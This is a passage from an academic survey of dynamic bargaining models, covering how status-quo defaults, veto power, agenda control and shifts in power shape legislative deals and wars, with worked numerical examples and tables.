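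The parties may also inherit only part of the agreement. If consumption shares carry over but investment falls to zero without a deal, a patient party can persuade a less patient one to invest by giving up some of its own consumption. This works only if the difference in their patience isn't too large, because a very impatient party prefers to invest nothing and can get that by refusing. If only the investment share carries over, the responder has no consumption to fall back on, and the proposer can take the whole surplus.

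### A restraint on overspending

A persistent policy can also protect legislators from their own later choices. *Spending-biased legislators* (Piguillem and Riboni, 2015) studies legislators who want to increase spending now and postpone the cuts. Disagreement makes policy persistent, which reduces the temptation to overspend.

Suppose extra spending is worth 3 to a legislator in the current round, but she expects to lose 1 in each later round that it continues. If the next legislature can easily reverse the increase, she votes for it. If opponents would block every future cut, her future losses have a discounted total of 9 at δ = 0.9, so she votes against it. The fear that extra spending will be permanent also stops useful spending in a recession, but here it keeps her from voting for an increase that would leave her worse off.

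In this example, restraint is worthwhile only if later legislators are also restrained, since otherwise spending will rise anyway. Piguillem and Riboni find that when legislators have low discount factors, one legislator's restraint encourages restraint in others, which multiplies the effect of a reform that promotes it. When discount factors are high, they find that the same reform can lead some legislators to rely on the restraint of others, and spending may rise.

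The size of existing commitments also matters. In Piguillem and Riboni's *Sticky Spending, Sequestration, and Government Debt*, the government must maintain a fraction of past spending. This requirement insures politicians against losing power and may give them less reason to run up debt. But if commitments are already large, as they are in the United States, the requirement strengthens the incentive to borrow, because a government that expects forced cuts overspends before they come.

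### What happens when parties can choose the next default

The models that predict deadlock and those that predict protection emphasize different effects of the same rule. *Explicit and implicit status-quo determination in dynamic bargaining* (Zápal 2012) combines both effects in one model. A permanent chair makes proposals to a second committee member, who can refuse them. The two want the same policy in some rounds and disagree in others. Under an implicit default, today's policy automatically becomes the next default. Under an explicit default, each proposal specifies a policy for today and a default for the next round, which may differ.

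The interest-rate example from the previous section fits this model, with the two members' sides reversed from Zápal's. The chair wants 4 percent and the other member wants 2 percent, except when both want 3 percent. Suppose they agree at half of their meetings, the discount factor is 0.5 and the inherited rate is 4 percent.

Under the implicit default, the chair keeps the rate at 4 percent until the first meeting when they agree. She then cuts it only to 3.25 percent, again to protect her position at later meetings, and the rate stays there forever. Under the explicit default, she can propose 3 percent for today while leaving the next default at 4 percent. Both members then get the rate they want whenever they agree, and she gets 4 percent whenever they don't. The table shows each member's long-run average loss per meeting, measured as the squared distance between the rate and the member's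 preferred rate.

| Default | Rate when they agree | Rate when they disagree | Chair's loss | Other member's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit | 3.25 | 3.25 | 0.31 | 0.81 |
| Explicit | 3.00 | 4.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |

The inherited default causes gridlock, but it also forces the chair to give up some of her bargaining position to respond to changing circumstances. If the default is explicit, meaning she can set it separately from policy, she no longer has to make that sacrifice. Zápal proves that, within the range his assumptions cover, the chair never prefers the inherited default and the other member never prefers the explicit one.

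Which rule gives the higher combined payoff depends on the starting default. If it already lets the chair have whatever she wants, the explicit rule lowers the combined payoff by

2φ²δr(1 − r)/(1 − δ),

where r is the chance of disagreement and φ is the distance from the shared ideal to each member's ideal when they disagree. The loss is 0.5 in the example and is largest, for a given φ and δ, when agreement and disagreement are equally likely. If the starting rate is between 2.25 and 3.25 percent, the explicit rule does at least as well as the implicit one, because the other member's position is strong enough to restrain the chair.

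That restraint may not last if the starting default is even slightly on the chair's side of 3 percent. When both members want 3 percent, the chair can offer that rate in return for a default closer to 4. The other member gains enough today to accept. If the default starts slightly on the other member's side, it moves toward 3 instead and goes no further. In Zápal's simulations, the committee can end up with either the chair in full control or a permanent default of 3, and from some starting points the outcome depends on whether both members want the same rate at the first meeting.

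Zápal suggests that the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee has used something like an explicit default. Its instructions have sometimes contained a "tilt", a statement about the likely direction of the next change. He argues that this can help the chair stay dominant. But a tilt is weaker than the defaults in his model, because the committee can ignore it without voting to replace it.

### Expiry dates and automatic adjustments

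*Efficiency of Flexible Budgetary Institutions* (Bowen, Chen and colleagues, 2016) models two parties who must agree on spending on a public good. Each round, one of them, picked at random, makes a proposal, and their preferred spending levels change over time. Letting the parties set today's policy separately from tomorrow's default can make bargaining fully efficient in this model.

Suppose that in a recession one party wants to spend 60 and the other 80, and that next year they will want 30 and 50. Each party's loss is the squared distance from its preferred level. If they set spending at 70 and it becomes the default, next year's proposer can get its preferred level because the other party will accept that level rather than keep 70. If each party is equally likely to propose, each expects a loss of 200 that year. If they instead set spending at 50 to avoid this uncertainty, neither can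 change it next year, but they spend less than both want during the recession.

A better agreement combines a permanent program of 40 with a temporary 30 that expires after a year, so spending is 70 in the recession and 40 afterward. Neither party can change the 40, because any change that benefits one hurts the other. Each party loses 100 for certain next year instead of an expected 200. If preferred spending were going to rise instead, the parties could combine a larger permanent program with a temporary cut, such as unpaid leave for public employees.

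With more rounds, the parties need several expiry dates so that they can set each future default separately. This works if they know when their preferences will change. If they don't, they can instead agree on a spending level for each possible state of the economy, and that schedule becomes the default. Bowen and colleagues prove that such bargaining is efficient, or has the same outcome as an efficient equilibrium, even if the schedule can't depend on who will be in power. The first proposer chooses levels that no later proposer can change to its own benefit with the other party's consent.

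Some programs already adjust in this way. Since 1971, US unemployment insurance has included provisions that extend benefits when unemployment is high, and in Canada the maximum number of weeks of benefits depends on the local unemployment rate. But it is hard to write a law that adjusts to some changes, such as shifts in the electorate's mood. Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that bargaining may still be inefficient when such changes affect what the parties want.

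Efficiency also doesn't guarantee a fair division of the gains. The first proposer only has to leave the other party as well off as under the original default, so an opposition that starts with a bad default may get little from a rule change that makes the schedule efficient. Zápal's chair benefits from flexibility for the same reason.

### When a fixed default works better

Dziuda and Loeper compare an inherited default with one that the parties' votes can't change. With a fixed default, the parties vote according to their current preferences. In the constructed example of deadlock with a lean of 0.3, gridlock that begins at R gives the right party an average payoff of 0.3 and the left party −0.3, while gridlock that begins at L gives both zero. A fixed default of L would give the right party 0.33 and the left party 0.12, and a fixed default of R would give them 0.42 and 0.03. Both parties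 would do better under either fixed default than under gridlock, wherever it began, although the right party would prefer R and the left party L.

Dziuda and Loeper prove that if a fixed default can differ between states of the economy, some fixed default gives at least as high a combined payoff as the inherited one. If the fixed default has to be the same in every state, the inherited default can do better. Suppose R is the better fallback in one long-lasting state and L in another. A fixed default of L is wrong whenever the first state occurs, while an inherited default tends to adjust once the parties agree to a change. The advantage is small in their numerical examples, and they conjecture that it is small in general.

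Their argument for fixed defaults assumes the parties choose between only two policies, so it leaves out the power to propose. With more options, the level of the fixed default matters too. A default of zero can strengthen the proposer, as it does for Romer and Rosenthal's school board. If the default lies between the parties' preferred levels, neither can move policy away from it, which protects both but can itself cause gridlock.

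A harsh default can sometimes help the opposition, however. *Fiscal Rules as Bargaining Chips*, by Piguillem and Riboni, studies limits on spending or borrowing that the parties can override by consensus. The opposition can demand concessions in return for its consent, which reduces debt under some conditions. A rule that shuts down the government gives the opposition the most bargaining power and leads to less debt when polarization is high, but a milder rule such as a balanced budget works better when polarization is low. The result seems to differ from that of the 2014 budget model because a fiscal rule gives the opposition something to veto when the government wants to exceed the limit. In the 2014 model, the opposition already has a veto, and a default of zero makes it painful to use.

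| Default rule | What it fixes | What it costs | What the parties must be able to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited | A new proposer can't undo the last agreement alone | Policy may not respond to changing circumstances | The terms of the last agreement |
| Fixed | Parties have no reason to defend a policy just for its value as a default | A bad fallback can give the proposer too much power | The fallback, and that it will apply if talks fail |
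| Expiry after a set term | Parties can meet a temporary need without changing the long-term default | The date may be wrong if change is unpredictable | The date, and which provisions end then |
| Tied to circumstances | Policy adjusts without a new agreement | Parties must agree in advance on what to do in each case | An indicator of circumstances that neither party can manipulate |

An inherited default is most useful when preferences are stable but power changes hands. In the two-round model of Bowen and colleagues, an inherited default is efficient in this case, while a default of zero is not. When the same party always proposes but preferences change, a default of zero can be efficient, and an inherited default generally isn't. Even when a default of zero is efficient, the party that never proposes may still prefer the protection of an inherited default.

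Expiry dates suit changes that the parties can predict, such as the end of a construction project. They are less suitable for recessions, whose length nobody can predict. In US tax law, the 1968 surcharge for the Vietnam War expired after two years, but the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-income workers, had no expiry date. For changes that recur and are easy to measure, such as shifts in unemployment or inflation, a default tied to an indicator works better than a fixed one.

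If the parties can't predict or measure the relevant changes, they can't avoid the conflict Zápal identifies. An inherited default is then safer for a party that rarely proposes, especially if the current default already favors the other side. If the current default slightly favors the party that rarely proposes, letting the parties choose policy and default separately can make agreements more responsive without letting the proposer dominate.

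## Whether a permanent advantage takes the whole surplus

A legislator who takes everything in the dollar game can lose it in the next round, because each round's proposer is chosen at random. A party with a permanent advantage might be able to keep what it takes. Nunnari (2021), in *Dynamic legislative bargaining with veto power*, gives one of the three legislators a veto, so a proposal needs that legislator's vote and one other. The other rules stay the same, including equal chances of proposing.

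When the founders of the United Nations were planning the Security Council in San Francisco in June 1945, delegates from smaller countries worried that members with a veto could use it to dictate outcomes. Nunnari proves that for any discount factor and any starting division, there is an equilibrium in which the veto player's share eventually comes arbitrarily close to the whole dollar.

### How the veto player ratchets up his share

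Suppose that under the default the veto player gets 40 cents, legislator 1 gets 60 and legislator 2 gets nothing, and that δ is 0.9. If legislator 2 proposes, she can take legislator 1's 60 cents, but the veto player will refuse any proposal that gives him less than 40. If legislator 1 proposes, she leaves the division as it is.

If the veto player proposes, he approaches legislator 2. Her vote would be free in a rotating dictatorship, but here it costs 45 cents. By refusing, she gets nothing this round, but the 60 cents stay within her reach for when she next proposes. Once money moves to the veto player, the others can't get it back. Nunnari's formula for her price is

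δ/(3 − 2δ) × the richer legislator's share,

which in this case is three-quarters of 60 cents. The veto player pays it, leaves legislator 1 with nothing and now holds 55 cents. The next time he proposes, he buys legislator 1's vote for three-quarters of 45 cents and moves up to 66. His share rises whenever he proposes and never falls in between.

The table starts from the same division. A patient legislator charges more for her vote, so the veto player gains less each time.

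| Discount factor | Veto player's share after his first proposal | After his second | After his third | Average number of rounds until he has 90 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 85 | 96 | 99 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 70 | 85 | 93 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 55 | 66 | 75 | 21 |
| 0.99 | 42 | 43 | 45 | 183 |

Giving the veto player fewer turns to propose also slows him down. At δ = 0.9, he needs an average of 10 rounds to reach 90 cents if he proposes half the time, and 90 rounds if he proposes a tenth of the time. He waits longer for each turn and pays more when it comes, because the others expect more chances to take the remaining money themselves. Only a complete ban on his proposals protects the others permanently. Under a ban, he keeps his starting share forever, and the other two pass the rest back and forth.

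If all three players start with a share, the veto player may first accept a cut to improve his later bargaining position. Suppose the default is 40 cents for him, 40 for legislator 1 and 20 for legislator 2. Legislator 2 can offer him 25, keep 75 and leave legislator 1 with nothing. He agrees because he can then buy legislator 1's vote more cheaply when he next proposes. His continuation value rises from $5.90 to $6.07, and the discounted gain just covers the 15 cents he gives up.

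If δ is below 3/5, no division can last in any equilibrium, including those with history-dependent punishments, unless the veto player has the whole dollar. Suppose the two legislators without a veto each have a share s that would otherwise last forever, worth s/(1 − δ). One of them can take the other's share without touching the veto player's. Even if she then lost everything as soon as anyone else proposed, she would expect 2s/(1 − δ/3), which is more than s/(1 − δ) whenever δ is below 3/5.

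### What happened in the laboratory

Nunnari tested the model on 96 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego in 2012 and 2013. Committees of three divided 60 units, worth $2, in each round. A computer picked the first default at random, and the same people held the veto throughout a session. After each round, the roll of a die decided whether the game continued, which gives players the same incentives as a discount factor. The chance of another round was 3/4 in four sessions (160 committees in total) and 1/2 in the other four (320 committees).

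| | Patient committees (δ = 0.75) | Impatient committees (δ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| **Share of all divisions** | | |
| Veto player has at least two-thirds | 36% | 43% |
| Veto player and one other share most of the money | 29% | 30% |
| Everyone has at least a quarter | 23% | 15% |
| **Chance of staying in the same category next round** | | |
| Veto player has at least two-thirds | 98% | 97% |
| Everyone has at least a quarter | 80% | 55% |
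| The two without a veto share most of the money | 67% | 29% |

The ratchet is clear in the veto player's average share, which grew over time and was larger in impatient committees in every round. The proposals he passed raised his share by an average of 7.7 units in patient committees and 12.8 in impatient ones. His partner gained 9.0 units in patient committees and 5.8 in impatient ones, so patient partners did get better terms.

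Nunnari's equilibrium predicts that any division giving substantial shares to both players without a veto will end at the first vote, but many of these divisions survived in the experiment. They also lasted longer in patient committees. The games were short, averaging about five rounds in the patient sessions and fewer than three in the impatient ones. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that the veto player moves ahead and stays ahead, but much weaker evidence on whether he would eventually take everything.

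### When the other two refuse to sell each other out

The model also has equilibria in which sharing lasts. Nunnari finds them when δ is above 0.68 and every legislator is equally likely to propose. Sethi and Verriest (2025), in *Endogenous limits on veto power in dynamic bargaining*, argue that these equilibria are the ones to expect in some cases. If the legislators without a veto are patient and start with large shares, each protects the other from expropriation, and the veto player can't take the whole dollar even in the long run.

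This constructed example shows how such a pact can hold. The default gives the veto player 40 cents and the others 30 each, and δ is 0.9. The others can refuse every change, but if anyone breaks the pact, Nunnari's ratchet begins. At best, a player who breaks the pact takes the whole dollar now and then loses it to the veto player. The table shows discounted totals in dollars, including the current round, for two probabilities that the veto player proposes.

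| | He proposes a third of the time | He proposes half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the others, if the ratchet runs | 2.18 | 1.77 |
| Each of the others, if the pact lasts | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| A traitor who takes the whole dollar | 3.27 | 2.48 |
| Veto player, if the ratchet runs | 5.64 | 6.45 |
| Veto player, if the pact lasts | 4.00 | 4.00 |

When the veto player proposes a third of the time, the pact fails. Either of the other players would rather take the whole dollar, and the veto player would let her, because even starting again from nothing is worth $4.29 to him. When he proposes half the time, the pact can hold, because a player who broke it would lose the money too quickly to benefit. The veto player may then be stuck at 40 cents, in which case more proposal power has reduced his payoff from $5.64 to $4.00.

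Sethi and Verriest write in their summary that the veto player can sometimes gain by giving the other players more influence over proposals, because this can break those players' cooperation. They therefore describe veto power and proposal power as possible substitutes.

Whether the pact in the example holds also depends on the starting division, because legislators who start with too little have too little to lose by betraying each other. With δ at 0.9 and the veto player proposing a third of the time, each of the other two must start with at least 33 cents. If he proposes half the time, 25 cents each is enough.

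The ratchet is an equilibrium even when the pact can hold, because neither of the two legislators gains by holding back alone if she expects the other to betray her. Sethi and Verriest choose between the pact and the ratchet by requiring the equilibrium to be coalition-proof. An equilibrium fails this test if some group could switch together to strategies that all its members prefer, and no member or smaller group would then want to break away. In the right-hand column, the ratchet fails because the two legislators could raise their payoffs from 1.77 to 3.00 by jointly refusing all changes, and neither would want to betray the other afterward. In the left-hand column, the same agreement would collapse, so it doesn't rule out the ratchet. Sethi and Verriest find only one symmetric, coalition-proof Markov perfect equilibrium in their model.

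Nunnari uses different tests and gets the opposite answer. He requires that a small change in the default change the parties' continuation values only slightly, and that proposers choose consistently among the divisions open to them. If the veto player sometimes proposes, then under these conditions his full appropriation of the surplus is the only lasting outcome, however patient the parties are. The pact in the example violates the first condition. Moving one cent from one legislator to the other would start the ratchet and reduce each legislator's payoff from 3.00 to 1.77. But a defensive pact often needs a sharp threshold like this, so continuity is a questionable reason to rule it out. Coalition-proofness also has a weakness, because it assumes that the weaker parties can find the better arrangement and coordinate on it.

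Sethi and Verriest say their results fit existing experimental data better than earlier models do. Nunnari's data support this in one respect, because patient committees kept sharing for longer. But the constructed pact explains only part of that sharing. At δ = 0.75 and equal chances of proposing, it must give each of the two legislators without a veto at least 44 cents, which leaves the veto player no more than 11. That might account for some of the lasting divisions between those two legislators, but not for the three-way splits, in which the veto player had at least a quarter. No equilibrium can explain permanent sharing at δ = 0.5 either, yet 55 percent of three-way splits there still survived from one round to the next.

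### A proposer who never gives up the floor

Diermeier and Fong (2011), in *Legislative Bargaining with Reconsideration*, find that voters can restrain a party that makes all the proposals, though it seems even better placed than one with a veto. They can do so because the party can always make another proposal. In the model, the proposer needs a majority, and each approved policy becomes the default. After every round the session continues with high probability δ, and the policy in force when it ends takes effect.

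In an example from the 2010 version, three players divide ten indivisible dollars, and the default gives 3 to the proposer, 3 to player 2 and 4 to player 3. If the first vote were final, the proposer would offer 7, 3 and 0, and player 2 would accept. With reconsideration, player 2 refuses, because player 3 would then have nothing to lose by voting to give the proposer all ten dollars. Player 2 therefore has a reason to protect player 3's share. The outcome is 4, 3 and 3, which gives the proposer three dollars less than if he could promise never to reopen the question.

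Diermeier and Fong find the lasting divisions by working down from the proposer's favorite, which gives him all ten dollars and lasts. A division that leaves only one voter with nothing can't last, because the proposer can get her vote without giving her anything. A division of 8, 1 and 1 does last. The proposer could improve on it only by leaving at least one voter with nothing, which would soon cost the other her dollar too, so both voters refuse. By the same reasoning, 6, 2 and 2 also lasts, and so on. With three players, every lasting division gives the two voters equal amounts, each at least as large as the smaller of their starting shares.

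With more players, the protection may not cover everyone. A five-player example from Diermeier and Fong (2008) starts from a default of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 dollars, with the proposer listed first. The proposer would get 7 dollars if the first vote were final. With reconsideration, one possible result is 4, 2, 2, 2 and 0. Three voters are enough to block the proposer, so the three who receive 2 dollars each protect one another and leave out the fifth player, who started with the most.

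This protection depends on indivisible units. Suppose there is a 99 percent chance that the session continues, and the proposer offers player 2 a bonus if she lets him cut player 3's share by a dollar. In the next round, he will use player 3's vote to cut player 2's share to the same level. Player 2 keeps the bonus only if the session ends before that round, so she would want a bonus of $99 to risk losing one dollar, and there are only ten dollars to divide. If the proposer could divide the money into cents, he could offer a bonus of 99 cents to take one cent from each of them, and then do it again. Indivisible units also protect the others against a veto player who shares the right to propose. Nunnari describes a 2017 model by Diermeier and colleagues in which the two players without a veto end up with equal amounts if everyone is patient enough, which requires δ above about 0.92 when there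 are ten objects to divide.

Even with indivisible units, the proposer can take everything in some equilibria. Diermeier and Fong acknowledge equilibria in which he randomizes over a series of proposals until he reaches his ideal point, but they point out that these equilibria disappear if the legislature must first vote on whether to take up the issue. Nunnari also constructs an equilibrium with a permanent proposer, indivisible units and very patient players in which full expropriation is the only lasting outcome.

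A known last round removes the protection altogether. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023), the same party makes every proposal and can't commit to later ones, but it gets its favorite outcome in every equilibrium, whatever the initial default. Diermeier and Fong's example shows why. In the last round, player 2 has no future to protect, so she would accept a split of 7, 3 and 0. One round earlier, player 3 foresees this and expects nothing if she refuses, so she may as well vote to give the proposer all ten dollars immediately. According to the working version, *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022), when a group divides a fixed sum and q of its n votes are enough to pass a proposal, n/(n − q) rounds, rounded up, always suffice for the proposer to take everything. If 51 of 101 votes are enough, that means three rounds, under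 a mild restriction on how voters behave when indifferent.

A veto or a monopoly on proposals therefore doesn't determine how much its holder gets. In Nunnari's equilibrium, patience alone only delays the weaker parties' loss, but it can stop the loss if they also start with enough to make betrayal unattractive. Each must then trust the other to refuse a bribe, both now and in later rounds. Such trust is easiest when each can see that the other would lose by accepting, and hardest when everyone knows which round is the last.

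### When today's share buys tomorrow's power

In these models, winning a larger share doesn't give a player a veto or extra turns to propose. In *The Emergence and Persistence of Oligarchy* (Hwang and Jeon, 2021), however, each player's share in one round determines both her chance of proposing and her voting weight in the next. If players don't discount the future, one or two of them end up with all the proposing and voting power. Relatively equal starting shares prevent one player from taking everything, but a two-player oligarchy still emerges and persists. With discounting, the result is the same as long as the players' shares aren't too small.

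Suppose three players start with a third of a dollar each, each player's voting weight equals her share, and a proposal needs more than half of the weight to pass. Any two can exclude the third and take 50 cents each. Neither should accept 40 cents, because the other would then have 60 percent of the weight and could take everything in the next round without anyone's help. At 50–50, each can block the other. The third player has no votes and never proposes, so she can't offer either of them a better deal.

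Jeon (2013), in *Dynamic Models of Endogenous Political Power*, the dissertation that preceded this model, separates voting power from the power to propose. When both depend on shares and all players are sufficiently farsighted, a group that doesn't start as a dictatorship never becomes one, and two oligarchs permanently divide everything equally. If shares determine only voting weights and everyone has an equal chance of proposing, one or two players can end up in control, depending on the starting division and how farsighted the players are.

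If shares determine only the chance of proposing and everyone keeps one vote, a permanent tyrant emerges. Giving the poor an equal vote can help the tyrant. When two players each hold half the dollar, the third has no money and no chance to propose, but she still has a vote. Whichever of the other two proposes next can use that vote to take the whole dollar, because the third player gets nothing either way. In Kalandrakis's game that proposer would probably lose the dollar in the next round, but here she also wins the right to make every later proposal.

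## What changes when power shifts between rounds

A legislator who loses a vote is bound by the result, but states, rebel groups and business partners can often fight or leave instead. An agreement between them lasts only while each side expects to do at least as well by keeping it as by breaking it. A power shift is a change between rounds in what each party could get by force or by leaving. It can therefore undo an agreement that both sides accepted.

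If one side concedes land, money or weapons in a settlement, the other may be stronger in the next round. The parties can slow this shift by agreeing to different terms. But one side may also grow stronger whatever the terms, for instance because its economy is growing faster.

### When concessions make the other side stronger

In *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, Fearon (1996) models two states that divide territory in every round. One state always chooses the division, and the other accepts it or goes to war. The winner of a war keeps all the territory permanently, but the fighting harms both sides. Each state's chance of winning depends on how much territory it held after the previous round, so the last agreement determines what each can expect if talks fail.

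Conceding land looks dangerous here, because the other state will use its new strength to demand more. Fearon nevertheless proves that the game has only one equilibrium and that it is peaceful, provided that the states can divide land as finely as they like, neither of them enjoys risk, and the odds of winning change gradually with land. The proposing state demands just enough to leave the other indifferent between accepting and fighting. Let x be the proposing state's share, P(x) its chance of winning with that share, and c the other state's cost of war. If the other state is risk-neutral, the demand in round t satisfies

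(1 − P(xₜ₋₁))/(1 − δ) − c = (1 − xₜ) + δ[(1 − P(xₜ))/(1 − δ) − c].

The left side is what the other state would get by fighting now, and the right side is its payoff from one more round of peace plus the discounted value of fighting next round from a weaker position.

In the simplest case, a state's chance of winning a war equals its share of the land. The proposing state then takes c(1 − δ)² more in every round. With a cost c of 1 and a discount factor δ of 0.9, that is 1 percent of the land, so a state that starts with half loses everything in 50 rounds. If land had no effect on strength, the proposing state would take 10 percent at once and then stop. The other state resists much harder when land affects strength because it fears later demands, but it can't credibly threaten a war over 1 percent.

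The outcome depends on how sensitive strength is to land. The table uses Fearon's formula with the same cost and discount factor, under the assumption that states with equal land have equal chances of winning.

| Gain in the chance of winning from 1 percent more land | Proposing state's final share if it starts with 35% | If it starts with 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percentage points | 70% | 70% |
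| 1 point | 100% | 100% |
| 2 points | 10% | 100% |

In the first row, a state that gives up land loses strength slowly. It soon has so little land relative to its strength that it would rather fight than concede more. The final division is the same from either starting point. It favors the proposing state, but this advantage shrinks as the losses from war fall. In the last row, each concession weakens a state so much that it has to make another, and the result depends on whether the proposing state starts with more or less than 40 percent of the land. If it starts with 35 percent, it has to give up land even though it makes all the offers.

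Fearon shows that this contrast holds whether or not one state makes all the offers. It holds for any procedure that lets both sides fight in every round, as long as the divisions always move in one direction and each state would rather fight than live forever with some of the possible divisions. But if strength is sensitive to land, a roughly equal start can lead to different outcomes under different procedures.

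### Why a sudden jump can cause a war

Peace is harder to keep if a small concession makes the side that receives it much stronger. Fearon mentions rivers, mountain ranges and the Golan Heights as places where this might happen.

In a constructed example, two states are equally likely to win a war, but one holds only 20 percent of the land. War lowers each state's payoff by 1, and the discount factor δ is 0.9, so holding all the land forever is worth 10. The poorer state can expect 4 from a war and only 2 from keeping its 20 percent, so it will fight unless the other concedes something. But any concession includes a mountain pass that would raise its chance of winning from 50 to 70 percent. The richer state can also expect 4 from a war, but at most 2.6 from giving up the pass (0.8 this round plus a future position worth 1.8 in today's terms), so it fights.

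A permanent equal division would give each state 5, which is better than war for both. The poorer state would promise to stop at half, but once it held the pass it would demand more. This is a commitment problem, in which parties fail to reach a mutually beneficial deal because one of them can't bind its own later conduct.

Something similar happens if the states can divide the land only in fixed units. Fearon finds that when states are patient enough, even a tiny unit is too much to concede, because losing it weakens them in every later round. Roughly equal and very unequal divisions then stay as they are, since neither state would gain by fighting. War occurs at moderate imbalances, where one state is strong enough to want more than it has.

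Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that indivisible goods do not by themselves explain war. Two sides equally likely to win a war could toss a coin for the territory and avoid the losses from fighting. They don't because the loser of the toss could still go to war.

Powell also questions how small a jump can start a war. In Fearon's model, any jump can do so if the states are patient, partly because a one-time cost of fighting becomes negligible next to an endless stream of benefits. Powell assumes instead that war permanently destroys a fraction d of the benefits. Any jump can still start a war if the state making the offers is demanding land. But if that state has to give up land, the jump must be at least d/(1 − d), or 25 percentage points when war destroys a fifth of the benefits. The state making the offers keeps everything the two save by avoiding war, so it is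 more reluctant to fight.

### Power that grows whatever the parties agree

A state that is growing stronger for reasons outside the settlement can only compensate the declining side, because asking for less won't slow the shift. Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, works out when such compensation is impossible.

Suppose that two parties divide one unit in each round, and that the whole stream of units is worth B today. Let M_R(t) be the least that the rising party can guarantee itself from round t onward, for example by fighting, and M_D(t) the same for the declining party. To prevent a fight, the rising party must offer at least M_D(t). It can hand over the whole unit today. For later rounds, it can credibly promise no more than what remains after it takes its own guaranteed amount, which is worth δ[B − M_R(t + 1)] today. If these two amounts add up to less than M_D(t), the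 declining party fights. Rearranged, the condition is

δM_R(t + 1) − M_R(t) > B − [M_R(t) + M_D(t)].

The left side measures how much the rising party's power grows in one round. The right side is the bargaining surplus, or what the two parties save by not fighting. Powell proves that if every efficient course of play reaches a point where this inequality holds, no equilibrium is efficient. Punishments and promises based on past behavior can't prevent this inefficiency, although they support efficient agreements among patient players when the same game repeats forever. In that repeated game, guaranteed payoffs don't grow, so the inequality never holds.

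The same inequality covers conflicts other than war. Powell applies it to rebels who attack while the government is temporarily weak, because the government would not keep its promises to them once it recovered. He also applies it to a party that seldom governs but is currently in office. Such a party may protect its program with rigid procedures, even though they make it work less well, because its opponents will soon be able to repeal anything less secure.

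### How fast power can shift

This constructed example compares growth in power that comes from the settlement with growth that doesn't. Two parties divide one unit in each round, and the discount factor δ is 0.9. If the declining party fights, it loses 1 unit and wins the whole stream with probability p. The stream is worth 10, so fighting is worth 10p − 1 to the declining party. The rising party makes all the offers, so it will always offer just enough to prevent a fight.

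Between this round and the next, p falls by g regardless of the agreement, and by a further k times the rising party's share. If the declining party accepts a share x, its chance of winning next round is p − g − k(1 − x). Accepting is worth x now plus 0.9 times the value of fighting next round. It therefore accepts only if

x ≥ p − 0.1 + 9g + 9k(1 − x).

The term 9g is the declining party's loss from being weaker in every later round. The last term is its loss from the strength the settlement itself gives the rising party. The table shows the smallest share the declining party will accept.

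| Source of the shift | Declining party wins with probability 0.70 | With probability 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | 60% | 85% |
| Settlement only, k = 0.05 | 72% | 90% |
| Settlement only, k = 0.5 | 93% | 97% |
| Outside growth only, g = 0.01 | 69% | 94% |
| Outside growth only, g = 0.04 | 96% | Impossible |
| Outside growth only, g = 0.05 | Impossible | Impossible |

If g is zero, an acceptable share exists for every value of k. The rising party can always ask for so little that it hardly gains any strength. At k = 0.5 and p = 0.7, for example, it takes about 7 percent of the unit, which lowers p by less than 0.04. (In Fearon's model, land determines how strong a state is, whereas here each round's share adds to the strength that the rising party already has. In both models, small enough concessions keep the peace.)

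Unlike growth that comes from the settlement, outside growth can end peace even if the declining party receives the whole unit. In that case, peace fails once g exceeds (1.1 − p)/9, which is about 0.044 when p is 0.7 and 0.017 when p is 0.95. This limit doesn't depend on k, because a rising party that takes nothing gains no strength from the settlement.

The stronger declining party tolerates a smaller fall in p because the rising party has less left to offer it. It would require 85 percent of the unit even without a shift, so the rising party can add only 15 percent as compensation. A party that wins 70 percent of the time would require 60 percent, which leaves 40. Both lose the same amount from a given fall in p, since each loses the same chance of winning the whole stream.

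These limits are much lower than the one in Powell's inequality. If a fight costs the rising party 1 as well, that inequality holds only when g is above (2.9 − p)/9, or about 0.244 at p = 0.7. When g is between 0.044 and 0.244, peace would be possible if the declining party could expect more of what the two save by not fighting. But a rising party that makes every future offer will keep those savings for itself. If the declining party made all the offers, it could tolerate a one-time fall of up to 0.244. Control over proposals can therefore determine whether the parties fight, whereas in the voting models it determined who got the money.

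### Slower growth and costlier fighting

Spreading a shift in power over more rounds can make peace possible. If p falls from 0.7 to 0.5 in a single round, the declining party fights before the fall. If p falls by 0.04 in each of five rounds, the parties can avoid war, but the rising party has to make large concessions early. The declining party gets 96 percent of the unit in the first round, 92 percent in the second and 80 percent in the fifth, then 40 percent once p stops falling. If p starts at 0.95, the same total fall of 0.2 must be spread over at least 12 equal steps to avoid war.

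According to Krainin (2015), relatively slow shifts in power can lead to preventive war if they persist, sometimes after a delay. Suppose p falls by 0.1 a round for five rounds, from 0.7 to 0.2. The declining party could tolerate any one of these falls if it made the offers. But even if it took the whole unit in all five rounds and everything the two saved by avoiding war afterward, its total would be about 5.87, which is less than the 6 it would get by fighting at the start.

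Economic growth may seldom shift power fast enough to cause war. Powell suggests that differences in growth rates are probably too small to cause wars through his mechanism, though he adds that realistic numbers are hard to choose for such simple models. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, call large and rapid economic shifts "exceedingly rare". Growth also doesn't automatically turn into military strength. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* gives the example of Japan and Germany in the 1980s. Their economies grew quickly relative to the American economy, but neither country built a powerful military or nuclear weapons, and the United States never considered them security threats. In contrast, building a nuclear weapon can abruptly change a country's position even if its economy is doing badly.

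A more damaging war raises the limit, especially for a strong party. If a fight reduces the declining party's payoff by 3 instead of 1, it tolerates a fall of 0.067 a round at p = 0.7 and 0.039 at p = 0.95.

The destruction a war would cause does less to prevent it if peace is expensive too. Powell describes a second mechanism, in which each state has to keep spending on its military to deter the other. If very patient states together spend 16 percent of their resources on deterrence and a war would destroy only 10 percent, at least one of them prefers to fight, even with no shift in power. President Eisenhower worried about such a choice in 1953, when he wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship.

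### Talking more often

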